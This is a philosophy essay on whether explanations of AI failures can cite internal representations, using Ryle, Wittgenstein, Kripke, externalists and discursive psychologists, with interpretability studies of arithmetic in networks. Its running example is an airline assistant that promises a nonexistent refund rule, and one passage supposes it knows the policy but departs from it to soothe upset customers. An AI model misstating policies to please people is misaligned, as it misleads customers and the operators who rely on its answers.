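Language models show the same gap between having a rule and applying it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave several models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. The open model Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. It carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums, so having the rule in the prompt did not ensure that the model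 followed it, and most of those correct answers came about in some other way.

The regress supports the fairly modest conclusion that people must be able to use at least some skills without guiding instructions (Hertzberg 2023, *Acting Automatically*). Other skills may still depend on instructions, and Ryle agrees that people often reflect before they act. The regress also concerns inner *acts* of considering rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that it is not an argument against the later view that inner *states* of grasping a proposition make the difference between intelligent and unintelligent conduct. The supplement adds that one cannot simply assume such states when arguing with Ryle, since their existence is part of the dispute.

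Ryle's account of intelligence resembles a practice-based explanation. In his example, a skilled clown trips just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal and where the children can see him. The audience applauds the visible performance, and no hidden performance in his head makes it clever. For Ryle, a skill is a disposition, a standing tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances.

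Jerry Fodor, a realist about beliefs, answered Ryle in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He admitted that if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to conceptual questions, then "I am in trouble" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*). But he argued that the same words can express two questions. If someone asks what makes a cereal the breakfast of champions, one answer is that many champions eat it. Another, if the cereal's advertisement is right, is that it contains certain vitamins. Likewise, the clown's cleverness may consist in rehearsal and timing, while processes in his brain cause him to trip at the right moment.

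Fodor answered Ryle's regress argument by pointing to computers. A processor follows a program's basic instructions because of how engineers wired it, without consulting further instructions on how to follow them. This seems a good reply to the argument as Ryle states it, because the processor is guided by a rule without any intelligent act of consulting it. Julia Tanney argues that Fodor's replies fail.

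A language model works in much the way Fodor describes. An activation pattern enters into the next round of multiplication and addition without anything inside the model reading it and deciding what to do about it. But if nothing reads the pattern, it is harder to say why it stands for a 30-day rule and not for something else.

### Wittgenstein on pictures and formulas

Wittgenstein raises this difficulty about people in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose that hearing the word "cube" brings a picture of a cube to someone's mind. The picture does not settle what she may call a cube, because under some method of projection it also fits a triangular prism. The same problem arises for formulas. A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2, and the pupil does so correctly up to 1000 but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil insists that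 he went on in the same way. He had understood the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", which fits everything he wrote up to 1000.

The argument runs as follows:

1. An inner picture or formula settles which uses are correct only if one takes it in a particular way.
2. If an interpretation tells us how to take it, that interpretation is another picture or formula, which one can also take in various ways.
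3. So if correctness depended on interpretations alone, any use at all could count as correct.
4. Some uses are plainly incorrect.
5. So something besides inner items and their interpretations must make them incorrect.

Wittgenstein looks for the standard of correct rule-following in what people do together. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) lists custom, training, agreement and shared "forms of life". When pupils told to keep adding 2 write 1004 after 1000, teachers correct them, and nearly everyone who has had the training writes 1002 without thinking about it. Discursive psychologists later drew on this idea in studying talk about the mind. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies it to machines, arguing that a machine can print correct sums without following the rule of addition, since rule-following requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct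 one's answers and ask for reasons. Wittgenstein objects to treating representation as the general explanation of meaning, but the same paper stresses that he does not deny that it sometimes occurs.

Whether language models take part in such practices is disputed. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), the philosopher Reto Gubelmann holds that training on human feedback draws them into norm-governed language use. *A Categorical Analysis* disagrees, arguing that a model does not understand a reward as a reason and bears no responsibility for what it writes, so people use models within their practices without the models being participants. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton takes an intermediate position, that a model can respond to norms, for example by revising an answer after a correction, without *owning* them, which would mean treating its statements as commitments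 for which others can hold it to account. This fits the refund case well, since the assistant might withdraw its promise if the customer pasted in the policy but could not honour the promise itself.

This dispute matters less for explaining a failure than it may seem. People can check a thermometer's reading against a standard without assuming that the thermometer takes part in their practices, and they can check the assistant's reply in the same way.

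Wittgenstein's pupil also shows why one might still want to know what is going on inside. A teacher who finds out how the pupil understood the order can predict that he will write 2006 after 2000. Correcting only the 1004 might not help the pupil at all.

### Kripke's "plus" and "quus"

Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), offering it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the right answer is 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a different function, *quus*:

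x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier answers fit both plus and quus. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. The argument also applies to real people who have added larger numbers, because each person has some number beyond which they have never gone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 and that her memory is perfect. He asks only what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. That fact has to rule out quus and show that 125 is the answer she *ought* to give.

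Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If she meant plus and not quus, some fact about her makes it so and determines how she ought to answer.
2. Her past answers fit both functions.
3. Any instruction she gave herself also has more than one reading.
4. Her dispositions to answer do not determine how she ought to answer.
5. No other fact about her does any better.
6. So no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

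The step about instructions blocks the reply that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. By "count" she may have meant *quount*, which matches counting only for small heaps. Any further instruction that explains "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

An engineer would probably look for meaning in dispositions, since running a machine shows what it tends to do. Kripke's sceptic has three objections. First, a person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so they fit both addition and a function that differs from addition for those numbers. Second, some people are disposed to make systematic mistakes. Suppose someone always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If she means whatever function fits her dispositions, then she is computing some other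 function perfectly rather than adding badly. The third and main objection is that dispositions concern what she would say, whereas the meaning of "plus" determines what she should say.

Kripke considers about ten candidate facts, and his argument is only as strong as his case against each. The weakest part may be his case against the proposal that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact, one that does not consist in any other fact. He calls this proposal desperate and finds it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums, but he allows that the proposal may be irrefutable.

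His own solution gives up the search for such a fact. On this view, we may say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases, we correct or exclude people whose answers do not, and there is nothing more to meaning plus than this practice.

### A machine that errs on large sums

Kripke extended the argument to machines in unpublished lectures, which Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, reports from an article by Jeff Buechner. An output counts as a malfunction only relative to the program that the machine is supposed to be running. If a calculator prints 5 for 68 + 57, we want to say that it has broken down, but the sceptic is asking which program it is supposed to be running. It does not help to say that the calculator would have printed 125 if it had worked properly, because calling 125 the proper output assumes that the program is addition.

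For example, an eight-bit memory register in an ordinary computer can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. If a program adds 200 and 100 in such a register, the total starts again from zero after 255, leaving 44. This is a serious bug in a shop's till, but some encryption programs rely on it. A computer scientist who commented on Feser's post observed that every practical machine has some limit of this kind.

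Neural networks also make errors on large numbers, though in a less orderly way. Barman and colleagues trained small language models to add numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. A version of Llama with a billion parameters, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94 per cent of sums right at those lengths, 0.1 per cent right on numbers one or two digits longer, and none right on numbers three or four digits longer.

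Barman and colleagues also tried to improve the model's inner representation of numbers. With ordinary training, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from the model's activations only 13 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. With extra training signals about numbers, the figure rose to 85 per cent, but the improved model got only 0.1 per cent of the longest sums right. They conclude that having a good representation is not the same as following a rule, though they grant that long numbers test both how well a model represents numerals and how well it adds them.

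Not all neural networks have this limit. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports trained models that added correctly at every length the researchers could test. It also describes an earlier system, the Neural GPU, which was trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits and then handled numbers of 2,000 digits, but failed on some highly regular numbers with only a few digits.

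The collapse on long numbers is less closely connected to Kripke's problem than Barman and colleagues suggest when they present it as the kind of result the problem would lead us to expect. Kripke's argument would apply just as well to a network that never made a mistake, since a perfect record up to a million digits also fits a function that departs from addition at two million. The collapse itself is an ordinary empirical finding about what the network computes, while the philosophical question is what makes it count as a failure.

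Examining the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, does not settle that question. Together with the program that runs them, the weights fix what the network will output for any pair of numbers it accepts. For most 18-digit pairs, that output is not the sum. One can describe this as addition that fails beyond 15 digits, or as flawless computation of a function that matches addition up to 15 digits and then takes whatever values the network produces. Nobody would want to compute that function, but this is a fact about people's purposes, which examining the weights will not reveal.

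A network's weights determine which function it computes, a question that Kripke's sceptic leaves open for people. A set of correct sums is compatible with many continuations, and which one a network learns depends on what else it is trained on. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition failed on sums longer than those they had seen. Models also trained on longer problems of a related kind, such as subtraction or finding where the carries fall, added longer numbers correctly. Engineers can find out which function a trained network computes by running it or studying its mechanism, but it is harder to say which function it should compute.

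### Finding the algorithm

In one well-known case, researchers worked out the whole mechanism. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on modular addition, in which totals start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes a version with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, in which 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 − 113 = 12.

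The network gets there by turning addition into rotation. Imagine the 113 numbers spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 68 corresponds to a turn of 216.6 degrees and 57 to a turn of 181.6 degrees. Together they make 398.2 degrees, which is one full turn and another 38.2 degrees, and that is where 12 lies. To combine the turns, the network uses a rule from school trigonometry,

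cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb),

and the matching rule for sines. Here ω is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out, a similar rule then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct total. With k = 1, the wrong answer 13 would score 0.998 against 1 for 12, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k. With k = 40, for instance, 13 scores −0.61.

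The network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so the worry about numbers too large for anyone to reach does not arise. The discovered mechanism shows that the trained network does not look up its answers in a stored table. It also rules out a function like quus, since the rotation works the same way at 57 as at other numbers.

It does not settle whether 12 is a mistake. Nanda and colleagues set the network a task in which 12 is right, but a shopkeeper who used the same network to add up prices would undercharge by 113 dollars and call that a failure. The shopkeeper might not notice the problem for some time, because just over half of all pairs have a total below 113, and the network adds those correctly.

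The mechanism also does not show that the network's states stand for numbers. If people used the same 113 symbols for the days of a repeating 113-day calendar, they could use the network to find which day falls 57 days after day 68, and the network would perform exactly the same rotation.

Conversely, networks can learn different algorithms for the same function, such as modular addition. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) mentions two that researchers have named "clock" and "pizza", and notes that a single network can run several in parallel. In large models, the algorithm may change from one case to the next. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula for how accuracy should fall as a task gets longer. The formula fitted the addition errors of two models but failed completely for Google's Gemini Pro. When the prompt made Gemini Pro follow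 one fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted its errors too, which suggests that the model had been using different algorithms for different lengths. If so, an explanation that cited a single algorithm would be wrong about many individual sums.

### Causes and standards

A common reply to Wittgenstein and Kripke is that they ask what meaning consists in, while someone investigating a failure wants to know what caused it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic explanations as attempts to reveal the causal structure behind a phenomenon. An engineer does not need to refute the sceptic to remove the components that carry out the rotation and see what happens to the answers.

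The reply is correct, but it shows only that inner causes survive the sceptical argument, and a representational explanation also needs those causes to have content. If nothing makes it true that a pattern stands for a 30-day rule, the engineer can still call the pattern a cause, but the words "30-day rule" are at best a useful gloss, as Egan holds.

Still, people who prefer practice-based explanations should hesitate before using Kripke against their opponents, because his argument applies to every word in the airline's policy. Customers and staff have applied the phrase "within 30 days" to a finite number of tickets, and their past decisions fit countless rules that treat the next ticket differently. The explanation "The prompt did not contain the refund policy" therefore needs content too, since it depends on what a document means. If agreement among people is enough to give the policy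 a definite meaning, something similar might be enough to give a state of the assistant definite content.

Appealing to a shared practice also gives only part of the explanation. As Barman and colleagues point out, a practice can fix which answer counts as correct without explaining what capacity produces the answer. For example, the practice of a community of shopkeepers makes 125 the right total for 68 and 57, but it does not explain why this machine printed 12.

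### Putnam, Burge and the world outside

Externalists accept that mental states have content, but argue that something outside the person helps determine it. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a compound other than H₂O. A person on Earth before the rise of chemistry and her double on the other planet are internally identical, apart from the water in their bodies. Yet her word "water" refers to H₂O, and her double's refers to XYZ.

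In 1979, Burge added an example that depends on how other people use a word, not on chemistry. A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. If he had grown up with exactly the same bodily history in a community where doctors also used "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh, his word would have expressed a different concept, and his statement could have been true.

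Both examples support the same argument:

1. Two systems can be alike inside but have different surroundings or histories.
2. In some such cases, their inner states have different contents.
3. So what is inside a system does not by itself fix the content of its states.

Externalism is now the orthodox view of mental content, according to *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year Olds*, although some philosophers still hold that people who are alike inside share at least one kind of content.

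Suppose two airlines rent identical copies of the same assistant and give them identical prompts, which refer to the company only as "our airline". A customer of each asks the same question, and both copies reply, "Our airline refunds tickets within 30 days." The activations are identical, but each reply is about a different airline. An engineer with a perfect record of the activations could not tell from it which airline either reply was about. The difference in this case is largely due to the word "our", but Burge's patient shows that ordinary nouns can also differ in meaning when the speakers' internal states are the same.

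This creates a problem for the claim that content *causes* behaviour. Moving a copy of the assistant from one airline to the other would change what its states are about, but not the wording of its reply. By the interventionist test, the content seems to make no difference. In 1980, Fodor concluded from cases like this that psychologists should explain behaviour only by what is in the head.

A less drastic answer is that content can pass the test within a setting even though it fails across settings. Engineers usually investigate one assistant in one setting. If they hold the setting fixed, swapping the 30-day pattern for the 14-day one changes the content, and it should also change which customers get a refund. Passing within a setting seems enough for most investigations, but the engineer has to say which setting she is holding fixed.

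### Function and training history

If surroundings and history help to fix content, a theory should specify which parts of them matter. The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that a state's content depends on its function, and that its function depends on which effects of its predecessors led to their survival. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but they exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore their function, and a heart that does not pump is defective even if it makes noise. Similarly, a state has the function of indicating something if earlier states of that kind survived because they indicated it.

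For a neural network, training could take the place of natural selection. Each training step adjusts the weights in a direction that would have reduced the error on the training examples, so internal states that help produce the required answers tend to persist. The theory clearly implies that the network with 113 numbers is working as it should when it outputs 12 for 68 + 57 in the shop, because training favoured that answer. The shopkeeper's till fails because someone installed the wrong network.

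Feser, again following Buechner, objects that for any program natural selection might have favoured, there is another with the same survival value, and nothing in biology favours one over the other. The objection also applies to the Llama model. Its training examples stopped at 15 digits, so training would have rewarded addition and "addition up to 15 digits, then anything" equally.

Millikan replied to Kripke on this point in 1990, arguing in outline that we should look at what explains the past successes. The model's outputs received low error because they were the sums of the two numbers. The clause about what happens after 15 digits explains none of those successes, so it is not part of the function. By that standard, the model malfunctions on 18-digit numbers. The reply works better for training than for evolution, since engineers often have a complete record of what they rewarded. But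 the record may not support the function they had in mind. If raters rewarded an assistant for confident answers, the states behind its false promise may have been doing what training selected them to do.

It is also debatable whether training is the right kind of selection. Leighton reads Millikan's theory as tying content to biological functions, which language models lack. Anyone extending the theory to these models has to argue that the functions need not be biological.

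### Cappelen and Dever on AI content

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) develop an externalist theory specifically for AI systems. Their opening example is Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. Lucie asks what makes the number 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, with its ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but this does not answer her question.

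The bank then explains that the network's programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the human ones. With other training data, the same initial network might have ended up predicting people's political affiliation or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of this causal history. They argue that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings, and that philosophers should restate them in more abstract terms before applying them to machines. They suggest a theory based on function to explain how a system applies a predicate such as "high risk" to a particular person.

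Their account accepts that the system represents things, but holds that factors outside the machine determine what it represents. SmartCredit's score can therefore have content even if an engineer finds nothing in the weights that corresponds to "credit", just as a contract has meaning that a chemist could not find by analysing the ink.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention determines which. Externalists often reply that a speaker can borrow the meaning of a word by deferring to other people, as we do with "Aristotle". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even borrowing depends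 on someone's intentions. If Sita merely repeats what she overheard about a bat, the original speaker's intention determines what Sita has reported.

Leighton responds that maps, diagrams and inscriptions have no intentions either, yet people still draw conclusions from them and correct them when they are wrong. This is a strong reply about *outputs*, since the customer can rely on the sentence about refunds, and the airline can correct it, whatever went on inside the assistant.

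An explanation that refers to inner representations needs more than a meaningful final score. Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. People use the final score to make decisions about loans, and the programmers compared it with human scores, but nobody ever used or checked the 13,483. Training might still have given some inner states content, if they helped reduce errors by carrying information about, say, late payments. Engineers would have to establish this for each state separately and could not infer it from the fact that the score has a meaning.

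### What follows for must, may and when

Ryle's regress defeats one general reason for saying that explanations *must* cite representations, namely that intelligent behaviour always needs an inner rule behind it. Anyone who still thinks that a particular failure requires such an explanation has to argue from evidence about that system, as the researchers did with Othello-GPT. The regress leaves open whether explanations *may* cite representations.

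Wittgenstein's argument implies that an inner state cannot supply the whole standard by which a reply is wrong, so a full explanation of a failure has to mention something public, such as the airline's terms. We can still cite inner content to explain why the assistant wrote what it did, if we separate the causes of a reply from the standard it is judged by.

Only Kripke's argument challenges whether explanations may refer to internal representations, and it applies to the meaning of policies and prompts as well as the content of activations. His solution would let us say that an assistant follows a 30-day rule when its answers agree closely enough with ours. The description would then be legitimate, but it would no longer refer to an inner fact that could have caused the reply.

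Externalism supports the view that explanations of AI failures may cite internal representations, and it also bears on when citing them helps. An engineer who only wants to stop an airline's assistant from giving a false reply can work on the activation pattern and ignore where its content comes from. To establish that the assistant misrepresented the airline's rules, she also needs to know where the airline deployed it and what its training rewarded.

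## Discursive psychology: mental-state talk as something people do

When an engineer says that the airline's assistant believed there was a 30-day rule, a philosopher of language may ask what could make her statement true, but a discursive psychologist would ask what she is doing by saying it. She could be excusing the assistant, blaming the company that supplied it, or assuring her manager that nobody lied to the customer. Discursive psychology developed largely at Loughborough University in England, where Derek Edwards and Jonathan Potter set out its programme in a 1992 book. They were writing about people, and they opposed psychologists who explained what people say by the attitudes, beliefs and memories stored inside them.

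### Talk as action

Edwards and Potter, in their introduction *Discursive Psychology*, study talk itself, which they describe as situated, action-oriented and constructed. They oppose the view that people form mental representations of the world and then put them into words. Psychologists who take that view study talk to find out what representations lie behind it. *Talking cognition*, by Potter and te Molder, traces the view to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that ideas are hidden inside each person and that we use words as signs to make them known.

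Talk is *situated* because it comes at a particular point in a conversation and often counters an account that somebody has given or might give. After a question, for instance, an answer is expected, though the other person can withhold it. Talk is *action-oriented* because people use it to agree, blame or invite, even when they seem only to be stating facts. It is *constructed* because speakers use words, idioms and stories to build descriptions that present a version of events and of the minds of the people involved.

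One of their recordings comes from a couple's first counselling session. The wife says that to her the marriage has been "rock solid" all along, but that her husband thinks very differently. The husband says that when they started dating they fought every single week. Edwards and Potter think it can be a poor description of such couples to say that each has failed to grasp how the other sees the marriage, because the two versions fit each other so closely. She plays down their "arguments" before he has mentioned any, and he then upgrades them to fights. Both also speak in extreme terms, which suits a first session, where couples explain why they need help.

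Discursive psychologists call the mind a *topic* of study, not a *resource* for explaining what people do. The husband begins his account by calling himself a jealous person. A psychologist who used jealousy as a resource would say that he quarrels because he is jealous. Edwards and Potter instead ask why he uses the word at that moment. A couple of minutes earlier, his wife had called his jealousy a major problem in the marriage. He takes up the accusation, then describes a marriage in which both of them fought from the start.

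### A reluctant defence of apartheid

Edwards and Potter's best-known examples concern prejudice. In the early 1980s, when South Africa was still under apartheid, an interviewer in New Zealand asked a man about a controversial South African rugby tour, which he supported. The man, called R in the transcript, says he would "like to see apartheid done away with", then asks whether anybody can come up with a positive way of doing it. He adds that it is all very well to say that people should have the vote, but that most of them "don't know what a vote is".

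R may sincerely oppose apartheid but see no practical alternative, or he may be prejudiced and know how prejudice sounds. Edwards and Potter do not choose between these readings. They observe that anyone who argues as R does invites the suspicion that he likes apartheid and has picked his facts to match. By first stating the opposite preference, R makes it look as if he reached his conclusion reluctantly, because of the facts.

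They find the same device in an interview about immigration. Asked about restrictions, the speaker says there have "got to be" some, adds "unfortunately", and says he would love a world in which people could go where they liked. The interviewer had asked what he thought and how he felt, and he answers both questions by presenting a fact about the world and a wish that goes against it. A conclusion sounds more factual when the speaker seems to have reached it reluctantly, whatever the subject.

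Edwards and Potter stress that this analysis does not commit them to a view on whether R's reluctance is genuine. They support the analysis with the order in which R says things, what he is replying to, and how other speakers use the same device. Another researcher could check all of this against the recordings.

Discursive psychologists' vocabulary is harder to keep free of references to mental states than they suggest. It seems R must anticipate a suspicion to design a remark against it, and anticipating something is a mental state with content. A defender could reply that R's remark can block a suspicion whether or not R anticipated it, just as a chess move can block a threat the player didn't notice. That seems right about what the remark does, but it doesn't explain why R made it.

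### Circularity and variability

One of Edwards and Potter's two arguments against explaining talk by stored attitudes is that such explanations are often circular. A psychologist asks people whether they agree with a list of statements, turns their answers into a score, and treats the score as a measure of an inner attitude. She then uses the attitude to explain what they say elsewhere. She might say that a woman speaks against immigration because of a negative attitude to it, but her evidence for the attitude is that the woman ticked boxes against immigration. Accident reports can be circular in the same way, when investigators infer from a crash that the pilot had lost track of the situation and then use this to explain the crash.

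The circularity is less of a problem if the attitude score predicts something beyond the questionnaire answers, such as who would rent a room to an immigrant. But the score might still be only a summary of how the person tends to behave, which would predict behaviour without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts the weather. To explain behaviour by an inner attitude, a psychologist needs a way to identify the attitude independently of the behaviour.

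Researchers can also build their conclusion into the way they ask. Potter and Edwards (1999), in *Social Representations & Discursive Psychology*, criticise a study of how people in India think about madness. The researchers reported that people held two different representations, one from traditional healing and one from modern psychiatry. But the interviewers had told participants that they were interested only in what the participants believed, not in factual or school knowledge. Potter and Edwards object that this instruction gave participants the distinction that the researchers then found. The study also could not show how the same people talk about madness when they criticise a neighbour or explain an absence from work.

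Something similar can happen when researchers study a language model. Suppose they label some sentences "honest" and others "deceptive", fit a probe to the model's activations, and report that the model represents honesty. The distinction came from their labels, and the model may be sorting the sentences by another feature that correlates with those labels.

The second argument starts from the observation that people evaluate the same thing differently as a conversation goes on. According to Potter (2012), in *Rereading Discourse and Social Psychology*, attitude scales mostly remove this variation. Averaging could do this because, on a scale from 1 to 5, someone who answers 3, 3, 3, 3 has the same average as someone who answers 1, 5, 1, 5, although only the first seems to have a settled view. We would expect evaluations to stay the same if they expressed a single stored attitude, but to change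 with the task if people use them to pay compliments, win arguments or make complaints.

Most psychologists would answer that an attitude never determines what someone says on its own. A man with a fixed dislike of his boss will describe her differently to his wife than to the boss herself, because he also wants to keep his job. This answer is fair, but if a psychologist can add further states whenever the talk changes, nearly any pattern of talk will fit nearly any attitude. She therefore has to say in advance which states she is adding and what they predict.

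The airline's engineers could run into the same difficulty. Suppose the assistant invents a refund rule in 30 per cent of its replies. It might do so at random, or whenever the customer sounds upset and never otherwise. In the second case, the engineers would learn far more from the customer's tone than from a stored rule. But the assistant might still represent the correct policy throughout and depart from it to soothe people, and the engineers could not rule that out by counting its replies.

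### Does the school deny inner states?

The sociologist Jeff Coulter thought Edwards and Potter had conceded too much to the psychologists they criticised. Coulter works in ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of their social world, and draws heavily on Wittgenstein. In *Discourse and Mind* (Coulter, 1999), he argued that discursive psychology still contained "Cartesian residua", remnants of Descartes's picture of the mind as a private inner realm. He also accused it of confusing the analysis of concepts with the empirical study of speech. People sometimes misuse words, and recordings of their speech do not show which uses are correct. He thought everyday phrases such as "it slipped my mind" were harmless, since we can paraphrase them without supposing that the mind is a thing.

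In much of the reply, *Rethinking Cognition* (2003), Potter and Edwards complain that Coulter quoted their summary of other people's views as if it were their own. But they also disagree with him about paraphrase. "He changes his mind" and "he is inconsistent" may describe the same conduct, but speakers use them to hold a person to account in different ways, and discursive psychologists study that difference.

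They illustrate the point with a call to a British helpline for reporting child abuse. The caller has described problems with her husband that may go back to his childhood. More than 43 minutes into the call, the child protection officer asks whether "in the very back of your mind" she had been toying with an idea about him. She has not said outright that she suspects him of having been involved in abuse, and the phrase lets the officer raise the possibility without claiming that she has. She replies twice that she doesn't know, and then that she possibly is playing with the idea. An analyst who replaced the phrase with a statement about the caller's behavioural dispositions would lose what the officer used it to do.

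Potter and Edwards say that studying how people describe mental entities doesn't commit them to affirming or denying that such entities exist. Their neutrality is partly tactical, because they had been trying to debate with cognitive psychologists and didn't expect to get far by starting with the claim that the psychologists' subject matter did not exist.

Their neutrality has limits, though. In the same paper, they call references to internal mental states "conceptually refutable", and in their 1999 paper they reject the model of people as processors of incoming perceptual information. The most consistent reading is that they reject explaining talk as the product of inner states but suspend judgement about the states themselves. Edley, who defends the school, also describes it as agnostic in *Never the Twain Shall Meet*. He reports critics' complaints that it has nothing to say about the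 "mind behind the mouth", or about why people find it so hard to change who they are.

If discursive psychologists make no claim about whether R has an attitude to apartheid, their work gives no reason to think that explanations of AI failures should exclude internal representations. It does weigh against the claim that explanations must include them, since discursive psychologists can describe much of what R's talk accomplishes without settling what he feels.

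### Knowledge claims as claims about behaviour

The psychologist Patrick Byers drew a bolder conclusion from research of this kind. *Discourse Analysis as a Solution to Interpretive Problems in Cognitive Development Research* (Byers and Xu, 2016) examines journal articles about what young children know about numbers. The articles focus on cardinality, the principle that the last word in a count tells you how many things there are. Children's grasp of this principle seems inconsistent. Some preschoolers count five objects correctly and say "five" when asked how many there are, then pick up only the fifth when asked for the five objects.

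Researchers have two standard explanations for such results. They can say that the child understands the principle but found the task too demanding, or that the child has memorised a counting routine without understanding it. Because researchers can use either explanation, they can reconcile almost any behaviour with almost any claim about what the child knows.

Byers and Xu began by separating the articles' claims about what a child knows from the reasons given for those claims. But they found a continuum between the two, in which the same sentence could be a conclusion in one place and evidence in another. They infer that "she understands counting" is a more general description of behaviour than "she can count these marbles". One can deduce the particular claim from the general one, and infer the general one from enough particular claims. When a child fails one task out of several, researchers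 often reclassify that task as a test of memory, which lets the general claim stand.

This explains the researchers' habits well, but it does not establish what their claims mean. A doctor who says that a patient has an infection may have only a fever and a cough to go on, and may argue back and forth between general and particular symptoms. But "infection" still refers to the cause of the symptoms and is not a general word for them. Byers and Xu accept that the nervous system has real capacities that produce behaviour, but they deny that words like "know" describe them usefully. Their case is strongest where behaviour is the only evidence, as it was in the studies they examined.

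### Byers on machines that report beliefs

Byers later applied this analysis to AI. Some researchers had proposed that machines should explain their decisions as people do, by citing what they knew or believed. Byers agrees with the aim, but argues that machine learning as it stands cannot achieve it:

1. To say that someone knows or believes something is to present what she did as one instance of a broader disposition.
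2. We can say it with confidence when there could be no other reason for what she did.
3. The behaviour of systems trained by machine learning is too unpredictable for us to rule out other reasons.
4. Such systems also do not take part in typically human forms of life.
5. So engineers can program a machine to report that it believed something, but the report will be meaningless.

Byers knows that people already talk about machines in this way. When roads overlap at a highway interchange, a driver may say that the GPS believes the car is on a different road. We might also say that an alarm clock knows to go off at six. Byers considers the remark about the clock trivial, because a clock can do so little that almost nothing else follows from it. Saying that a person knows what time to get up implies that she could tell you the time, set a different alarm, or explain why she has to be up. If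 the airline's assistant told the customer, "I believed that the rule was in force," she would likewise expect it to have refused someone on day 31, and perhaps to have checked the policy if it had any doubt.

The second step needs some care. *Authorship and ChatGPT* maintains that we can fully account for how language models behave without positing any mental states. But if any alternative explanation were enough to defeat an ascription of belief, we couldn't ascribe beliefs to people either, because a neuroscientist might one day account for human behaviour in terms of cells. In everyday life, the alternatives that matter are narrower. When we ask whether a child added the numbers, the alternatives are that she guessed, copied her neighbour, or remembered the answer.

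A small calculation shows how much turns on these alternatives. Let q be the chance that someone who cannot add would still give the right answer by some other route. If we start at even odds, and assume that anyone who can add gets the sum right, then after one correct answer

P(can add | correct answer) = 1 / (1 + q).

For a child alone at a desk with an unfamiliar sum, q might be 0.02, which makes the probability 0.98. The sum may have been in a language model's training text, so q might be 0.6 for the model, which makes the probability only about 0.63. After five correct answers to sufficiently different problems, it rises to 1/(1 + 0.6⁵), or about 0.93, provided that getting one right by another route doesn't make it easier to get the next one right that way. Judging by these invented numbers, Byers is right to distrust a single performance by a machine, but more varied testing can make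 up for much of the difference.

When Byers argued around 2020 from the premise that machine-learning systems are unpredictable, he could cite image classifiers that confidently named objects in pictures no person could recognise. Current systems are steadier in some areas. *Six misconceptions about large language models* credits them with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, pointing to systematic generalisation and multistep reasoning, though it also says they lack the stable internal state that human-like understanding would require. In arithmetic, "it knows how to add" would have badly misled anyone who relied on the small Llama model whose accuracy collapsed beyond 15 digits, but it would have been a reliable guide to the networks that added correctly at every length researchers could test. Byers's premise is therefore no longer true of machine learning in general,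 and engineers have to check it for the system and task at hand.

Even where the premise holds, the conclusion seems too strong. If the assistant says that it believed in a 30-day rule and then grants a refund on day 45, its statement has led us to expect a refusal that did not happen. That makes the statement misleading and probably false, but not meaningless, because a meaningless statement would not have led us to expect anything.

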